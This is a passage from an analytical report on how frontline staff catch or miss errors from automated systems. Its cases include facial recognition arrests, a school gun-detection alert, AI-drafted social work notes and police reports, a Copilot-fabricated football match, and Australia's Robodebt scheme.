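| Image | After two men beat a security guard on a train platform, detectives had a blurry still from a surveillance camera | Whoever ran the search, by rejecting the image as too poor |
| Search | The software returned Gatlin's mug shot | The detectives, by looking for other evidence that placed him there |
| Witness | Detectives showed the guard photographs and steered him | An officer who did not know which photograph showed the suspect |
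| Arrest | Police treated the identification as confirmation | A supervisor, prosecutor or judge who asked what linked Gatlin to the crime besides the match |
| Jail | Gatlin spent 16 months there and needed more than two years to clear his name | His defence, which eventually did |

The software's supplier and the police department had both warned that a match was not probable cause for an arrest. The detectives ignored both warnings, and the lead detective later conceded in court that steering the witness had been improper. The decisive failure was therefore at the third step, where the detectives made the guard's identification depend on the match instead of using it as a separate test.

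The same thing can happen without any steering. The software picks a face because it resembles the culprit, and police then place it among filler photographs that resemble the culprit less. Even an honest witness is likely to choose it. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups tainted in this way. In other cases, including the more recent one of a woman named Williams, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the two pictures after seeing the software's answer.

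Contrary evidence did not always prevent an arrest. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. In Detroit, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was visibly pregnant, after an analyst passed on her name from a match to a 2015 mug shot. Maryland police arrested Alonzo Sawyer in 2022 over an assault on a bus driver, and his wife then supplied the evidence that reportedly cleared him, according to the AI Incident Database. The database also lists Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed for three days in July 2024 over a cheque fraud.

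These cases cannot give an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches led to correct arrests, and some innocent people may have pleaded guilty or never learned that software had picked them out. They do show that the suspect's family and lawyers often did the checking instead of the police.

### Detroit turns a habit into a rule

Since 2024, Detroit police have needed something besides a lead before showing a suspect's picture to a witness, which careful detectives have always wanted. The requirement came from a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested in 2020 for stealing watches. The city paid Williams $300,000 without admitting liability.

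According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, the June 2024 settlement bars Detroit police from arresting anyone solely on a facial recognition result, or on a line-up that directly follows one. Police must have independent, reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold a line-up. The settlement also requires training, and an audit of cases since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

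In Gatlin's case, a rule like this would have stopped the detectives before they reached the witness, but St. Louis already had a rule and they ignored it. Detroit differs less in the wording of its rule than in having an audit and a court, which give someone outside the investigation a reason to look at the file. The line-up rule is also easier to audit than a general warning to be careful, because an auditor can check whether the file contains other evidence dated before the line-up.

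### A cancelled alarm in Baltimore County

Camera software can misidentify objects as well as faces. On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software, which scans the school's camera feeds for guns, flagged the bag as a possible weapon.

The people whose job was to check the alert judged it correctly. In a letter to families, the principal wrote that the district's safety department had quickly reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. But the principal had also received the original alert and, not knowing it had been cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him before they found out what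 had triggered the alert.

The superintendent said the program had done what it was supposed to do, which was to raise an alert for people to review. That describes the software and the reviewers fairly but leaves out the message between the reviewers and the principal. As in Romford, the alert went to two places at once, and people at one could act before hearing from the other. The report passed through two people before it reached the officers, which may have made it sound more certain although neither had added any evidence. The principal was also in a position to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

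The district could send alerts to the principal only after review, or require her to confirm with the reviewers before calling the police. Either change would delay the response to a real gun, which is a serious objection in a school. Sending the cancellation to everyone who received the alert, and requiring them to acknowledge it, would have almost no downside.

### An instruction to believe the match

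Officers in London and St. Louis were free to doubt a match, but US immigration officers may have less reason to. Their phone app, Mobile Fortify, compares a person's face with government records. In October 2025 the technology news site 404 Media quoted Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, as saying that immigration officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said officers could ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate.

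This is an opposition politician's account of what officials told him, so it is weaker evidence than a written order. It also describes permission to ignore a birth certificate rather than a command to do so, so an officer could presumably still read it and let the person go. But permission would remove much of the reason to look, and would protect an officer who did not. London's identity checks resolve false alerts only because documents can outweigh the match.

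The app's results do not justify that much trust. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that the app had returned two different names for the same detained woman in Oregon, both wrong.

### Who checks the camera

These systems can mistake an innocent person for a wanted one or a harmless object for a gun. In London, people are assigned to review alerts, as they were in Baltimore County. American detectives are supposed to corroborate a facial recognition match as part of any investigation, but outside places like Detroit they may face no consequence for skipping this step.

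Almost any officer can check a facial recognition match by comparing two photographs or reading an identity card. In a live deployment several people can do this, but in a retrospective search the check may depend on one detective who already believes the case is solved. Colleagues who handle the case later tend to see it as that detective presents it.

If staff in London's control rooms began approving every alert, the number of mistaken stops would rise. The force publishes figures on false alerts, but there are so few errors a year that the rise might amount to only four or five people, which would be easy to attribute to chance. It is even harder to detect when a detective no longer corroborates matches. As at the Allegheny hotline, the lapse shows only when the software is wrong, and in the detective's case only if an innocent person has the evidence and help to prove it.

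## AI-drafted records: social workers' notes and police reports

AI tools now draft social workers' case notes from recordings of visits and meetings, and police reports from body-camera audio. A worker who was present must then decide whether the draft is fit to go on file. Nobody can test a written account of a conversation the way an officer can test a facial recognition match against an identity card, or a nurse can test a sepsis alert with a blood sample.

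### What makes a draft hard to check

Two careful social workers would write different notes on the same visit, and both could be accurate, so there is no single correct version to compare a draft with. A draft can also mislead without containing a false sentence, by emphasizing the wrong things.

Omissions are harder to spot than invented details. An hour of conversation runs to perhaps 8,000 words, so a 400-word note leaves out about 95 percent of them. Most of those words don't belong in the note, but the worker has to notice when a remark that does belong is missing, and nothing in the note shows that it was left out.

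She will notice only if she remembers the remark. Social workers say they like the tools partly because they can stop taking notes and give people their full attention, according to a researcher in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar run by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. This helps families, but it leaves the worker with no notes of her own to compare with the draft. She can check the transcript or recording if she still has it, but that takes up some of the time she hoped to save.

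### What British social workers found in their notes

The best evidence on how British social workers handle this comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies the effects of AI on society. According to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, the institute held 39 interviews across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Most interviewees were social workers who had used the tools, and the others included managers who bought or evaluated them.

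In *Scribe and prejudice?*, the institute's associate director, Parker (2026), writes that the social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about the tools. They spend only about a fifth of their working week face to face with the people they support, and much of the rest on records. Some interviewees said the tools had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one social worker who no longer turned on a laptop at weekends or worked into the early hours.

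But even the enthusiasts had seen errors. One draft indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, which the client had never mentioned, and the worker caught the error before it entered the case notes. Other drafts contained gibberish or the wrong names. Some included remarks about the weather or a pet when the worker wanted the note to focus on parents whose arguments were distressing their child. One social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

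The study's sample was too small to show how common such errors are. Oliver Bruff, the researcher at the CELCIS webinar, explained that local authorities mostly evaluate the tools one council at a time and measure time saved, not the quality of the records. Parker adds that even a careful reader may miss some faults. If a tool tends to describe women's needs slightly differently from men's, each note may look fine alone, and somebody would have to compare hundreds of them to see the pattern.

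### Two minutes or line by line

Local authorities made social workers responsible for checking and correcting each draft. The workers accepted this as part of their professional duty but disagreed about what it involved. Some skimmed the draft for about two minutes, looking for glaring errors, then pasted it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and took so long that they saved no time. Parker describes checking times ranging from a few minutes to hours.

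Every authority assigns someone to check the drafts, but this variation means that the safeguard depends on who does the checking. A social worker who spends two minutes reading a draft would probably catch an invented reference to suicide. She is much less likely to notice that the draft attributes the grandmother's worry to the mother, or that it omits a remark. Whether such an error enters a child's file therefore depends on which social worker visited the family, and neither the family nor a court reading the file later can tell how she checked the draft.

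None of the interviewees said that AI errors were getting into their own records, but several worried about their colleagues' records. One had seen a child's file that contained the wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat. This suggests that some workers' checking is less reliable than they believe.

Stephen Morgan, service director at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the CELCIS webinar that staff must edit every note and take ownership of it. He said line managers then check that the records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. A manager can judge whether a note is specific and well written, but she can't tell whether it is true because she was not at the visit. She may also have less reason to question a note that no longer looks machine-made.

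The public also cares whether a person checks the draft. At the same webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which carers in England read about a needs assessment. Most were content with the AI tool when the description mentioned a social worker checking its summary, but they judged the process much less favourably when it did not. The social worker who reads the summary in two minutes and the one who checks it line by line would both fit that description, so people may be consenting to a more careful check than they will get.

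### How Draft One turns audio into a police report

Police reports raise the same problem, and they can help convict someone. The best-known tool for drafting them is Draft One, made by Axon, the American company that also sells Tasers and body cameras. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. He selects the recording, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether he made an arrest, and chooses a length (300 to 500 words is standard). The program suggests details to add, which he can type or dictate. A language model then writes the narrative.

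The model works from words and does not process the video. If a man clenched his fists and nobody mentioned it, the draft will leave it out unless the officer adds it. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see as it happens. Where the program detects a gap, it inserts a bracketed prompt for the officer to complete.

The officer is responsible for correcting the draft, and Axon offers agencies several ways to make sure that he reads it.

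| Safeguard | What the officer must do | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketed prompts | Fill in or delete each one before submitting | Anything missing that the program did not recognise as a gap |
| Planted errors (optional) | Find and remove absurd sentences | Errors that sound plausible |
| Minimum change (optional) | Alter between 10 and 40 percent of the words | Errors in the words he leaves alone |
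| Signed statement | Type his name to confirm that he reviewed the report in detail | Anything, if he signs without reading |

One of Axon's sample planted errors describes a spy network as "a group of highly trained squirrels". Removing this error shows that an officer looked at the page, but not that he compared the draft with what happened. The minimum-change rule is an even weaker check, because moving words around counts as a change. An officer can meet the target without correcting a mistake, and must change a draft even when it is accurate.

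Draft One is off by default for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, which is a stronger safeguard, but agencies can switch it on for these cases. They can also give staff access to the tool without access to the recordings, which is Axon's default for any newly created role. An officer with those permissions could check the draft only against his memory and an automatic transcript, which may contain the same mistakes as the draft.

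By signing the standard statement, the officer confirms that the report matches his recollection and that he is willing to testify to its accuracy. But the draft may contain things he does not recall. Fortune (2024) reported on a sergeant in Oklahoma City who had searched for suspects with a police dog for nearly an hour. Draft One wrote up the search in eight seconds, and the sergeant called the result "100% accurate". The draft included a colleague's remark about the colour of the suspects' car, which the sergeant did not remember hearing. The detail may well have been correct and useful, but he could not have confirmed it from memory.

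### The draft that disappeared

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version, so the draft was gone once the officer had copied the text into his report and closed the window. The logs showed that he had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what he had changed. If a report described a "threatening gesture" that never happened, nobody could establish afterwards whether the officer or the program had introduced it.

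Some departments could not identify which of their reports began as AI drafts. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months only because it required each one to include a disclosure that staff could search for. EFF also obtained a message in which Axon admitted that a bug had, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

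Axon did not dispute that the drafts disappeared. One of its product managers told a police audience that this was deliberate, because the company did not want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and prosecutors. Another executive argued that an officer using a word processor would not have to keep every draft either. EFF replies that these reports, unlike word-processed drafts, have two authors, the AI and the officer. EFF has the better argument, because the point of keeping the first draft is to see what the human check contributed.

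Axon has since announced a feature for December 2025 that lets American agencies keep the original draft, as California now requires. The feature is off by default and doesn't keep the officer's intermediate edits, but an agency that turns it on can compare the first draft with the final report. The guide also describes a usage report covering every officer. EFF's strongest criticism no longer applies to agencies that choose to keep drafts. Axon also has a voluntary programme that compares drafts with the reports officers submit, so the company may already know more than the public does about how much officers edit (Axon, 2025).

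Even a complete comparison would not show whether an officer left a draft unchanged because it was correct or because they had not read it. The Spanish and Polish override counts have the same ambiguity. Here, an auditor could at least resolve it for a sample of cases by listening to the recordings.

### A frog in Utah, and the hours saved

In December 2025 the police in Heber City, Utah, found an AI-written report in which an officer turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel said in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background and the software had picked up the dialogue. The department was testing Draft One and a rival called Code Four. Vice attributes the error to Draft One, but FOX 13 News does not identify the tool. An account in the AI Incident Database describes a similar report but attributes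 the error to a Harry Potter film, and also mentions a magic book that granted wishes.

An error this silly is easy to catch, and it could pass for one of the errors Axon plants. The software treated speech from a television as part of the incident, and that fault is more worrying than the frog. If the family had been watching a crime drama, the software could have reported a threat that nobody in the room had made, in a sentence that looked normal.

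Keel still liked the software he used, Code Four, and said it saved him six to eight hours a week, but that is not evidence for Draft One. EFF describes the research on Draft One as mixed, with some agencies finding no real savings and others praising the tool, although their own data varied from one officer to another. The eight seconds in Oklahoma City are also a poor measure of the time saved, because they leave out the review. The sergeant would normally have spent 30 to 45 minutes writing the report, and replaying the whole search to check the draft would have taken longer than that.

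### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police in England got into trouble with a general-purpose AI assistant. In October 2025 Birmingham's safety advisory group barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a November match at Aston Villa. The group relied on advice from the police, whose material referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United that had never taken place.

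The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake had come from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to the Home Affairs Committee, saying that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot. The chief inspector of constabulary found other inaccuracies in the force's case for the ban and concluded that confirmation bias had influenced it. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired within days.

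As far as the public account shows, nobody at the force looked up the fixture before the material went to the advisory group. The group was reading a police document and had little reason to suspect that a chatbot had supplied part of it. Effective checking began only after the ban, when MPs and others questioned its grounds. A social worker checking a note has to remember the conversation, but the officers could have found this error in a minute by looking at a list of past matches. However, the claim supported a conclusion the force already favoured, which gave them less reason to doubt it. The force's leaders also did not know where the claim had come from, so their first explanation to Parliament was wrong.

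### Should the police stop using these tools?

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (July 2026), Sam Relins and Daniel Birks of the University of Leeds argue that such failures are built into the way public services use language models. They start with the older kind of system, which does one defined task. A face-matching program, for example, gives a score with a known error rate. The officer adds information the program lacks, such as the suspect's alibi, and doesn't have to check how the program reached the score.

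A language model that summarises evidence does the officer's analytical work. To find an error in the summary, the officer must already know what a correct one would contain, or work it out. An officer who already knows hardly needed the summary, and one who has to work it out is repeating the job the tool was supposed to do. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can have the full saving or meaningful oversight, but not both. They add that fluent prose is persuasive whether or not it is right, and that a model's explanation of its conclusion may not reflect how the model reached it.

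They also reject the common compromise of allowing the tools only for low-stakes work, because a summary of an incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is in danger. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers have developed ways to test it for particular police tasks and an independent regulator with the power to refuse approval has judged the results.

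The social work interviews partly support Relins and Birks, since the workers who checked line by line were the ones who saved no time. But the trade-off between careful checking and saving time is less strict than they make it. Reading 400 words is quicker than writing them, so a worker who remembers a visit well can check a note carefully and still save time. Their argument applies most strongly when the reviewer has no first-hand knowledge of the material, as when an analyst receives a summary of files he has not read. It applies poorly to the West Midlands error, because checking that one claim would have taken far less work than writing the advice.

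They also give little information about how good records are without AI. Parker thinks tools used responsibly may produce records as good as, or better than, a stretched social worker's own notes. A tired officer writing from memory at the end of a shift would probably have left out the colour of the car. Nobody has yet shown whether AI-drafted or handwritten records contain more serious errors. If handwritten records do, pausing the use of AI would lead to more of those errors.

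Morgan's council, which could not afford more administrative staff, tried a transcription tool in an adult protection social work team with many vacancies and recorded savings of up to nine hours a week. The figure may be too high, because Morgan championed the tool and the council had not yet repeated its wider study of how staff spend their time. Even a third of that saving would matter to a team working unpaid overtime.

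The time saved leaves room for checking only if workers keep some of it. Morgan promised not to use it to increase caseloads, but said some other areas had done so. One manager interviewed for the Ada Lovelace study wanted to see whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. Lipsky would have expected this. Parker argues that employers should set aside part of the time saved for review, which would do more for accuracy than telling staff to be careful.

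People with a stake in policing mostly prefer setting conditions on AI to banning it. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics. Of the five groups that rated AI transcription and translation of calls, statements and interviews, one called the risk low, three called it medium and one called it unacceptable. The medium rating meant use only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks, which Relins and Birks would say nobody knows how to carry out.

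For police reports, the case for a pause is stronger than the case against it, because there is little evidence that AI drafts save time and an error can help put someone in prison. Forces could also gather the missing evidence without relying on the tool. Officers would write their own reports as usual while researchers compared them with AI drafts and the recordings. In social work, the reported benefits are larger and the worker usually remembers the visit, so protected time for checking drafts seems a better first step than a pause.

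### Only the people who were there

People who review AI drafts have to catch invented statements, misattributed remarks and missing information. They are much better placed to catch invented statements than missing information. Checking is formally their job, and in both professions they answer for the result. Social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors the tool introduced, and police officers have declared themselves ready to testify. Both could become "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for the failures of an automated system they had little control over. An officer who lied in a report might also blame the program, which would be hard to disprove without the original draft.

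Very few people can fully check an AI-drafted note of a home visit, because usually only the social worker and the person she visited know what was said. By contrast, thousands of Spanish officers could in principle have questioned the same risk score. The social worker's colleagues can correct the grammar, remove the cat and query an odd name, but if her memory of the visit is poor, they can't make up for it.

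If a social worker stopped checking the drafts, she would still sign the notes and they would still arrive, probably sooner. One social worker said that when her team discussed the tool, they usually talked about how they used it and how much time it saved, rather than about quality. Judged by time saved, the colleague who had stopped reading her drafts would seem to be using the tool most successfully.

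## Robodebt: what happened when Australia removed the caseworker's check

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, was simple rule-based automation with no machine learning, and its central calculation was a division that anyone could do by hand. It belongs here because caseworkers had checked the same kind of data for years before the government took them out of the process. Nobody knows what would happen to a British council's files if its social workers stopped reading their drafts, but a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, established what happened in Australia after the checks stopped.

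### What compliance officers used to do

Under Australian law, income support depends on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that people get help when they have little or no work. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the payments service that the Department of Human Services then ran. The tax office separately holds earnings figures reported by employers, often as a total for the whole year. For some years, the department had compared the two and treated a mismatch as a reason to open a file.

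According to the overview of the Royal Commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files each year, the ones with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer looked through the file for an explanation and contacted the recipient. If the figures still did not match, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records before the department could raise a debt. Officers seldom spread a person's pay evenly over a period, and when they did, it was often because the person agreed that their earnings had been steady. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, recalls in the podcast *The woman who exposed Robodebt* that she and her colleagues avoided this averaging as much as they could.

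In 2015 the department proposed to pursue 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, which would have taken 43 years at the officers' old pace. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from these cases. The Royal Commission thought the estimate ignored the officers' earlier work. The officers had already picked out the worst files from each of those years and had probably found most of the money.

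### A letter instead of an inquiry

Under Robodebt, the department wrote to recipients telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed with the employer's figure, the program divided that figure evenly across the fortnights of the period under review. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, and could add a 10 percent penalty.

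The burden of proof had moved to recipients, who had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number to make people respond online.

The department removed the caseworker's check more than a year before it took most staff out of the process. From July 2015 it ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff still handled the cases but under the new rule. According to the podcast, managers told them to stop looking at the files. The online version went fully live in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. Its intended form was close to what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy.

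### Thirteen fortnights of work

Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. Her employer gives the tax office the right total but lists her as employed for the whole year. To calculate the resulting debt, assume a simplified benefit rule, invented for this example, in which the first A$100 earned in a fortnight does not affect the payment and each further dollar reduces it by 50 cents.

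| | Fortnights 1–13, in work | Fortnights 14–26, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What the program assumed | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | None, as she received no benefit | A$200 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$2,600, and the penalty raises it to A$2,860. She owes nothing.

If the employer had entered the real dates, the program would have divided by 13 and reached the right answer, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. Under the old process, an officer had several chances to discover that she had stopped work halfway through the year. Her file might have recorded it, she could have said so on the telephone, and the employer's pay records would have confirmed it. Under the new process, she could trigger a debt by logging on and correctly confirming the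 employer and the total, because the program then averaged her income, and nothing on the screen warned her that it would.

The department had reason to expect this. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95 percent differed, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The summary does not give the size of the differences, some of which may have been small. In a 2015 pilot, about 60 percent of recipients did not respond to the department's attempts to contact them, so averaging would be the normal outcome. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a senior manager stopped it. By 27 January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online process.

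### The money and the deaths

After the scheme collapsed, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The scheme never produced the promised savings. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to deal with enquiries. In September 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, announced a further A$475 million in compensation to settle an appeal arising from a class action by recipients.

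Some recipients had been overpaid. The Royal Commission could not say how many, or how many of the debts were worth the cost of collecting.

Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them. The Royal Commission knew of another death that appeared to have followed a discrepancy letter, and was confident there had been more. One mother, Kathleen Madgwick, lost her son Jarrad in 2019, when he was 22 and had just learned of a debt. The Canberra Times quotes her statement that an automatic system will always miss a person's vulnerability if nothing on file shows it. Sometimes the department did have the information. In 2015 it learned that another man had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, but his record lacked the marker that should have alerted staff, and he later died. An officer who read his file and telephoned him would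 have had a chance to see that a demand for money was dangerous, though this might not have prevented his death.

### What staff told their managers

Taylor began raising concerns in early 2016, first with her supervisor and a compliance help desk, then with her director. She thought the new process gathered too little information to establish whether a debt existed. She warned that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act", because staff had to ignore evidence that people owed nothing (quoted in Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

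In January 2017, as newspapers ran many stories about false debts, the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, told staff that it had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor wrote back in February that Campbell was being misled. Senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had failed to engage with her concerns.

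Another Centrelink worker had gone to a journalist in January. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, compiled by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, lists the faults the worker alleged, including that officers were not allowed to check the automated result against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. The minister, Alan Tudge, dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes after hearing of the allegations, and none of them addressed incorrect debts. A media statement called the worker's claims incorrect, even though the department found it needed to introduce a manual check.

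The new manual step came before any calculation that used averaging, but it did not restore the old inquiry. Averaging resumed in August 2017, and the department used it in 52 to 66 percent of debt calculations over the three financial years from 2017. A careful reviewer can still approve a false debt if the instructions accept averaging as proof.

When people challenged a debt inside the agency, staff could not explain it either. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions from 2014 to 2017, told the inquiry that the debt team used to send an explanation with each debt. Under Robodebt there was no explanation, and InDaily (2023) reports him saying that staff were not trained to review the averaged decisions. A Senate committee's report, reproduced by barnoldlaw (2022), cites the case of a disability pensioner with a brain injury in which employees were unable to override the automated process.

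Some managers allegedly responded to objections with threats. Jeannie-Marie Blake, a compliance officer, is suing the Commonwealth over her treatment. She says that when she objected to averaging casual workers' income in mid-2016, her team leader told her to carry on, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service. Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*, reports that the Commonwealth denies receiving her concerns about the scheme's lawfulness.

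Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*, reports that frontline staff who wrote anonymously to the inquiry said they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. People writing in 2023 already knew how Robodebt had turned out, so their memories are weaker evidence than documents from the time. Such documents exist for Taylor's warnings. The exhibits listed in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 19 − Hearing Block 2, 13 December 2022* (2022) include emails about her concerns from January 2016 and her "Respectful correction" to Campbell. They show that at least some staff understood the error early and told people with authority, but not how many did.

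Managers had a strong reason not to listen to staff. Karen Harfield, who ran the compliance division, told the inquiry that senior staff resisted an overhaul because the budget required more cases, according to The Canberra Times. In its briefings to the minister throughout 2016, the department reported record numbers of reviews and left out what staff were saying.

### What stopped the scheme

Institutions outside the department had little more success at first. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, had advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. In 2017 officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who then reported that the system's debts were accurate on the information available. A tribunal set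 aside some debts and ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone was not sufficient evidence. The department corrected the cases of people who won, did not appeal, and kept averaging for everyone else. Few people heard about these rulings, because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

Robodebt ended through the courts, as Polish profiling did. Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. That September the solicitor-general advised that averaged tax data could not by itself establish a debt, and in November the government stopped relying on it.

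Findings against individual officials took much longer. In September 2024 a public service taskforce found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Campbell accounted for 12 of the breaches, including a failure to respond sufficiently to public criticism and whistleblower complaints, The New Daily (2024) reports. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people it examined. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former social services minister Scott Morrison. It did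 not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions would be inadmissible in a criminal trial.

Two of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) directly address how managers ignored their staff. They call for genuine consultation with frontline workers on new programmes, and for feedback processes that require managers to respond. Either might have got Taylor a better hearing in 2016, but she still would not have had the power to stop a debt.

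### How good was the old check?

The case shows that officers' inquiries had been preventing false debts, and that staff who saw the error had no way to stop the system. How many errors the old inquiries had missed is unclear, because the 2014 comparison used the manual calculation as its standard, and there is no sign that anyone checked whether that calculation was correct. Officers had also examined only the most suspicious files, so their results reveal little about the hundreds of thousands they never opened. Those unopened files probably included some real overpayments, and some people whom officers did pursue may have paid debts they did not owe.

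Robodebt is also an imperfect test of taking people out of a process, because the department changed the standard of proof at the same time. The manual version of 2015 and 2016 helps separate the two changes, since it kept staff in the process but still relied on averaging when people did not respond. The officer's duty to find out what recipients had earned had protected them, and a person who only applied the new rule could not provide the same protection.

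Compliance officers had caught debts that were too large or did not exist. This was part of their job, and they had legal power to demand an employer's records, which makes this the most formal check of the six cases. Any trained officer could do it, so it did not depend on Taylor or any other individual. But because the check was formal, the government could abolish it everywhere at once through a budget measure whose description did not mention the change.

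The officers saw the problem within months of the caseworker's check being removed, and by the end of 2016 recipients, journalists and welfare groups were describing it in public. The department kept raising debts by averaging until November 2019, apart from a pause of some months in 2017.

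## How much safety rests on frontline staff

Robodebt is the only one of the six cases in which a government abolished the check. In the other five, staff still do the checking, or are supposed to. The table compares all six cases on the same four questions.

| Case | What error do staff catch? | Is the check part of anyone's job? | How many people can do it? | Would anyone notice if it stopped? |
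|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection hotline | Risk scores that are too low | Deciding on the report is; checking the score is not | Any screener who opens the records | Probably not, until the next software fault |
| Hospital alerts | False alarms, and standard treatment that would harm a particular patient | At Duke, yes; at the bedside, only partly | At Duke, any response nurse; elsewhere, a nurse willing to defy an instruction | At Duke, within about a week; elsewhere, probably not |
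| Spanish and Polish scores | Risk levels that are too low; profiles that shut people out of help | Yes | Any officer or clerk who fills in the questionnaire | In Spain, mainly after a killing; in Poland, only if logged changes stopped |
| Camera alerts | Innocent people matched to wanted ones; a harmless object taken for a gun | Yes, though American detectives may skip it without consequence | Almost any officer | Hardly, because the errors are rare or stay hidden |
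| AI-drafted records | Invented, misattributed or missing remarks | Yes | Usually only the worker who was there | No, and the drafts would arrive sooner |
| Robodebt | Debts that were too large or did not exist | Yes, until the government removed it | Any trained compliance officer | Yes, within months, but the department carried on |

### Duties that failed and habits that worked

Job descriptions are a poor guide to whether staff correct a system's errors. Polish clerks had the authority to change a profile but hardly ever did. The Allegheny screeners largely compensated for scores that were too low, even though nobody had asked them to verify scores.

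The Duke nurses' habit of reading the record before phoning a physician also began informally. Elish, quoted by MIT Sloan, says people respected the nurses' autonomy and left them free to improvise. Adam Hart had much less freedom, and his check worked once, because a physician happened to overhear the argument.

Other checks existed mainly on paper: the warnings that detectives in St. Louis ignored, a social worker's two-minute skim of a draft, the manual step that Australia added to Robodebt in 2017, and the power to change a profile in Poland. Spanish officers' power to change a risk level may not belong with these, because there is too little evidence to say why they so rarely used it.

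Governments removed two formal checks altogether: the Australian compliance officer's inquiry and, decades earlier, the Dutch prosecutor's power to reduce a speeding fine.

In every case, staff had access to something the software lacked, such as the caller's account, a visible catheter, an identity card, the memory of a conversation or an employer's pay records. The cases differ most in how many people had that access. Anyone on shift at the hotline can open a family's file, but only one social worker heard what the grandmother said. Most of the other cases suggest that safety depends more on ordinary staff who have something to check against and a few minutes to do it than on a few unusually brave people, though Hart's story gives the opposite impression.

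### How common the arrangement is

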